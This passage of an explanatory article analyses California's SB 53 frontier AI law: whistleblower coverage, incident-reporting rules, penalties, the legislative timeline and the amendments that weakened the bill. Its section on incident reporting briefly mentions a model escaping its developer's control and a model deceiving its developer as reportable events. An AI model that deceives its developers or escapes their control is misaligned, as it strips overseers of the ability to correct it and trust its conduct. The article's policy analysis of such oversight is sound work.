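According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors argued in April that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a similar problem in 2024. He told a US Senate committee that departing employees would lose their equity in the company unless they agreed not to criticise it, the San Francisco Public Press reports.

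CalChamber argued in September that existing law was enough and that AI did not need special rules. It cited a state law protecting workers who report unsafe working conditions, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law chiefly concerned with corporate fraud. Neither is designed for an engineer who thinks that a model could endanger the public. California's general whistleblower law does not cover such a concern unless the engineer reports a violation of law, and it protects only employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. This excludes contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety work such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. CalChamber praised existing law for protecting only reports of illegal conduct, because this made the rules clear, but the bill's sponsors wanted to remove that limit.

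The coalition had a stronger argument about abuse. In July it warned that many people might qualify for protection and expose trade secrets or damage a company's reputation. It objected to calling contractors "employees" because this could confuse their legal status elsewhere, but it suggested protecting both groups under the term "covered person". The legislature went further and removed contractors altogether. The final text defined a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Bennett notes in the September analysis that outside red-teamers and auditors therefore lost their protection.

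This change divided the bill's supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the law more likely, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy thought the result was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definition and predicts long, expensive lawsuits because the law leaves the available remedies unclear.

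The final text, as the September analysis describes it, protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the disclosure rules. The employee does not have to be right, and nobody has to have been hurt. A common criticism, reported by the San Francisco Public Press, is therefore mistaken in claiming that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from those who correctly predict a catastrophe. The confusion probably comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm. That definition helps determine which employees the law covers, not what they can report.

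The bill would therefore protect a safety tester who warned the attorney general before release that a model might help someone kill hundreds of people. It would not protect a colleague in marketing who had seen the same test results and gave the same warning. It also would not protect the tester if the danger was to ten people, unless the developer had also broken the disclosure rules. Rosenberg and the other critics are right that these are large gaps. Leaving out contractors is the hardest to justify because they do so much safety testing.

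### Were the deadlines and penalties fair?

CalChamber argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. But the July bill required the report to include only the date, the reasons the event counted as an incident and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The final text also allowed developers to amend a report later, which addressed most of the remaining concern.

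The coalition also wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct any violation before a penalty applied. This would have done little harm for a misplaced web page, but it would have undermined the 15-day deadline for incident reports. A developer could have missed the deadline, waited for the attorney general to notice, and then taken another two months to report. The committee's July amendments had offered 30 days, and only for the mildest first violations.

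CalChamber's case against the penalties was stronger in September than in July. It complained that the bill imposed "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That figure was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was. But the July amendments had capped the fine for an innocent and harmless mistake at $10,000, and the final text dropped both this lower cap and the period for correcting mistakes. The final text also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, so it helped companies that committed the worst violations more than those that made small errors. The new maximum was at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

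CalChamber also asked that a false statement count as a violation only if the developer made it intentionally, or at least recklessly. The final text instead exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company could therefore still violate the law by calling its model safe without a reasonable basis, even if it believed the claim.

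## How did the bill get from the July hearing to the governor's signature?

The privacy committee approved SB 53 with its own amendments on 16 July 2025, and Newsom signed a considerably weaker version 75 days later. The Assembly made the important changes in two rounds, on 2 and 5 September. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), an online record of the bill.

| Date | Step | Vote |
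|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The privacy committee approves the bill with amendments | 10–0 |
| 17 July | The Assembly adds those amendments to the text | – |
| 29 August | The Appropriations Committee approves the bill with further amendments | 11–1 |
| 2 September | The Assembly adds the Appropriations amendments | – |
| 5 September | The Assembly amends the bill again, on the floor | – |
| 11 September | The privacy committee approves the new version | 12–1 |
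| 12 September | The full Assembly passes the bill | 59–7 |
| 13 September | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs the bill | – |

Early accounts give different totals for two of these votes. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the July committee vote as 9–0 on the day, and LegiScan's history still does, although its roll call has ten ayes. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gave the Assembly floor vote as 45–7, while the final record has the same number of noes but 14 more ayes. This is probably because the Assembly lets members add their votes after the result is announced, provided that the outcome doesn't change. Both counts were above the 41 votes the bill needed.

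### The last month in the legislature

The Appropriations Committee considers what a bill would cost the state. On 20 August it put SB 53 on its suspense file, where it holds costly bills until it decides on them together. It released the bill nine days later with amendments that removed the independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

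The floor amendments of 5 September rewrote most of the transparency rules. SB 53 therefore returned to the privacy committee six days later, under Assembly Rule 77.2.

The hearing was brief. According to CalMatters' transcript, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, and CalChamber's representative mostly referred members to its letter. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked most of the questions. She asked how the state could be sure it would not stifle innovation, and whether malicious developers with less than $500 million in revenue would escape notice. Wiener answered that the bill had to balance safety against the burden on start-ups, and that no law stops everyone who is willing to break it.

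Bauer-Kahan added that employees could warn the state about dangerous models. This only partly answers Dixon, because the whistleblower rules apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. The rules also cover smaller models at those companies, as Wiener pointed out.

Dixon also asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them, though a representative of Anthropic had spoken in support a few minutes earlier. Dixon voted for the bill. Only Assemblymember Macedo voted against it, after supporting the smaller bill in the Judiciary Committee on 1 July.

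The 29–8 vote was the full Senate's first on the transparency rules. In May, the Senate had passed the earlier whistleblower and CalCompute bill 37–0, with three senators not voting, so at least five of the eight opponents had voted for that version.

### Who asked for the changes?

In the Assembly Privacy Committee's September analysis, Bennett writes that the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Wiener told the committee that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, "including the administration", before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript.

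None of them said who had asked for which change. Some of the changes match requests in CalChamber's letters. The evidence of the governor's involvement concerns the amendments of 5 September, so it does not show that his staff wanted to drop the audits, which the Assembly had removed three days earlier.

### The thirteen changes

Bennett lists 13 changes since July, three of which mainly concern who has to comply. The legislature raised the revenue threshold, limited the bill to models above the compute threshold, and replaced the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covers with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting in 2027. It also removed the attorney general's duty to propose a new law if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk.

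Some of these changes made the bill broader. The revenue test now counts a company's affiliates, so a small AI laboratory owned by a very large company can still qualify as a large frontier developer. The bill also now places some duties on frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which would have had none under the committee's July amendments.

However, the basic transparency report that smaller frontier developers must publish contains very little about safety. It must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on using the model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the signed text.

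Two more changes concern the definitions, especially the definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would fall outside the new definition if a hacker directed the model through it step by step, because a person was overseeing the model. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Falls in share value do not count toward the $1 billion threshold, so an attack that did $300 million of damage to a company's systems and reduced its market value by $2 billion would not meet it.

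### What developers disclose and report

The signed law's frontier AI framework is less detailed than the July protocol, and developers do not have to explain in it how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Their transparency reports no longer have to cover outside testers' independence, their access to the model or any limits on what they can disclose. The law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a company could, for example, truthfully report that outside testers took part without mentioning that they had only two days to test the model and could not publish their findings.

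The legislature added a few requirements. The framework must cover how the developer uses national and international standards and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year.

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The July bill set no limit on the schedule, so the state may now learn of these risks more regularly. Bennett's list also includes the exemption for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

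Developers also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, and far fewer events now qualify. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Loss of control no longer counts if it only damages property, so a developer would not normally have to report a model that escaped its control and destroyed $500 million of data. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

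These definitions weaken the committee's 24-hour rule, even though its wording survived. Except in cases of deception, an event now counts as an incident only after serious harm has occurred. So the rule will usually not apply to a bioweapon that nobody has used yet, although Bennett repeated his bioweapon example in September.

The new text also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard violates the California law. Bennett suggests this could help create a national reporting system.

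### Whistleblowers and enforcement

The legislature removed contractors, unpaid advisers and board members from the whistleblower protections. It also deleted a separate ban on contracts that stop outside safety firms from reporting catastrophic risks or violations to the authorities. Employees outside safety roles still have the right to report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, according to the signed text in CalMatters' record of the bill.

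The remaining changes on Bennett's list concern enforcement. The legislature dropped the audits, lowered the maximum penalty and barred cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban applies to local rules adopted since 1 January 2025, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could not pass a stricter law.

The act's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Wiener was right to tell the committee that smaller companies would have "some level of obligation", but the state has little means of enforcing it under this law. Bennett describes the penalty clause correctly in the September analysis but doesn't point out this limit.

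Enforcement also became a smaller job for the Department of Justice, which had expected to spend about $2 million a year on the July version. Bennett reports a lower estimate in the later floor analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection: at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, if the department hires staff to bring cases. The Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for its new duties.

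### What became of the committee's amendments?

CalMatters' record includes the marked-up text from each round of amendments, so readers can trace the committee's July additions into the signed law.

| July amendment | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50 | Kept |
| Count later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold | Kept |
| Publish capability thresholds | Kept in weaker form, for large frontier developers |
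| State in each transparency report whether the model has reached a threshold | Removed on 5 September |
| Report the first time a model reaches a threshold | Removed on 5 September |
| Disclose whether the developer can promptly shut down its copies of a model | Removed on 5 September |
| Explain the decision to release each model | Removed on 5 September |
| Cover only developers with revenue above $100 million | Raised to $500 million, with lighter duties below that |
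| Warn an authority of imminent danger within 24 hours | Kept |
| Summarise incident and whistleblower reports each year | Kept, with the work split between two offices |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 | Removed on 2 September |
| Set penalties by knowledge and risk, up to $10 million | Replaced on 5 September by a maximum of $1 million |

Bennett's list of 13 changes does not mention the shutdown disclosure or the duty to report a first threshold crossing, and neither is in the signed law. Losing the shutdown disclosure mattered little, since it never required developers to be able to shut down a model. The duty to report a first crossing mattered more because the state would have learned that a model had become dangerous before anyone was hurt. Officials might still learn this from a developer's confidential summaries, but only if the developer's assessments of internal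 use reveal it.

The rule on thresholds stayed in the bill but also became looser. The July version required a developer to describe the thresholds themselves in specific detail, while the signed law requires it to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing them. Bennett reads this as still requiring developers to disclose the thresholds they will use, but a company could argue that a general account of its method is enough.

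In his analysis for the floor vote, Bennett goes further and writes that transparency reports would show whether a model had reached a threshold, but the 5 September text requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. He also describes the whistleblower provisions in terms of "critical risk", a phrase from the spring version of the bill. Members who relied on this analysis would have thought the bill somewhat stronger than it was, although Bennett also listed the 13 changes and referred them to the fuller September analysis.

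### A theft under both versions

Suppose a company has $300 million in annual revenue and a model above the compute threshold. Thieves copy the model's weights. Nobody is hurt, and the company says nothing. A safety tester on contract there finds out and reports the theft to the attorney general three weeks after the company discovered it.

Under the July text with the committee's amendments, the company is a large developer because its revenue exceeds $100 million. The theft is a critical safety incident even though it has harmed nobody, so the company broke the law by not reporting it within 15 days. The tester counts as an employee, because the definition includes contractors who assess catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish the tester for reporting a violation. If the company knew it had to report the theft, it faces a fine of up to $100,000. The maximum rises to $1 million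 for a first violation if the failure to report created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

Under the signed law, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, assuming affiliates' revenue does not bring the total above $500 million. The theft is not a critical safety incident because nobody has died or been injured, so the company does not have to report it under the act. The tester is a contractor and is not protected by the act or by California's general whistleblower law, which covers only employees.

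A company with $600 million in revenue would not have to report a harmless theft either, so the higher revenue test does not end the duty to report. But the company would have had to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it had failed to follow that framework. If the thieves had used the model to injure someone, both companies would have to report the theft, but only the larger one could face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

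The result would also change if the company employed the tester directly. A tester on staff would be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the theft had created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, for example because the thieves planned to attack a power grid. The company would still have no duty to report the theft itself.

### The signature and what followed

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it six days later as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In his signing statement, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

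The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By then Hochul had signed New York's RAISE Act, with changes that brought it closer to SB 53. SB 53 as signed does not require developers to undergo audits. California returned to AI auditing in September 2026 with two separate laws, SB 813 and AB 1405.
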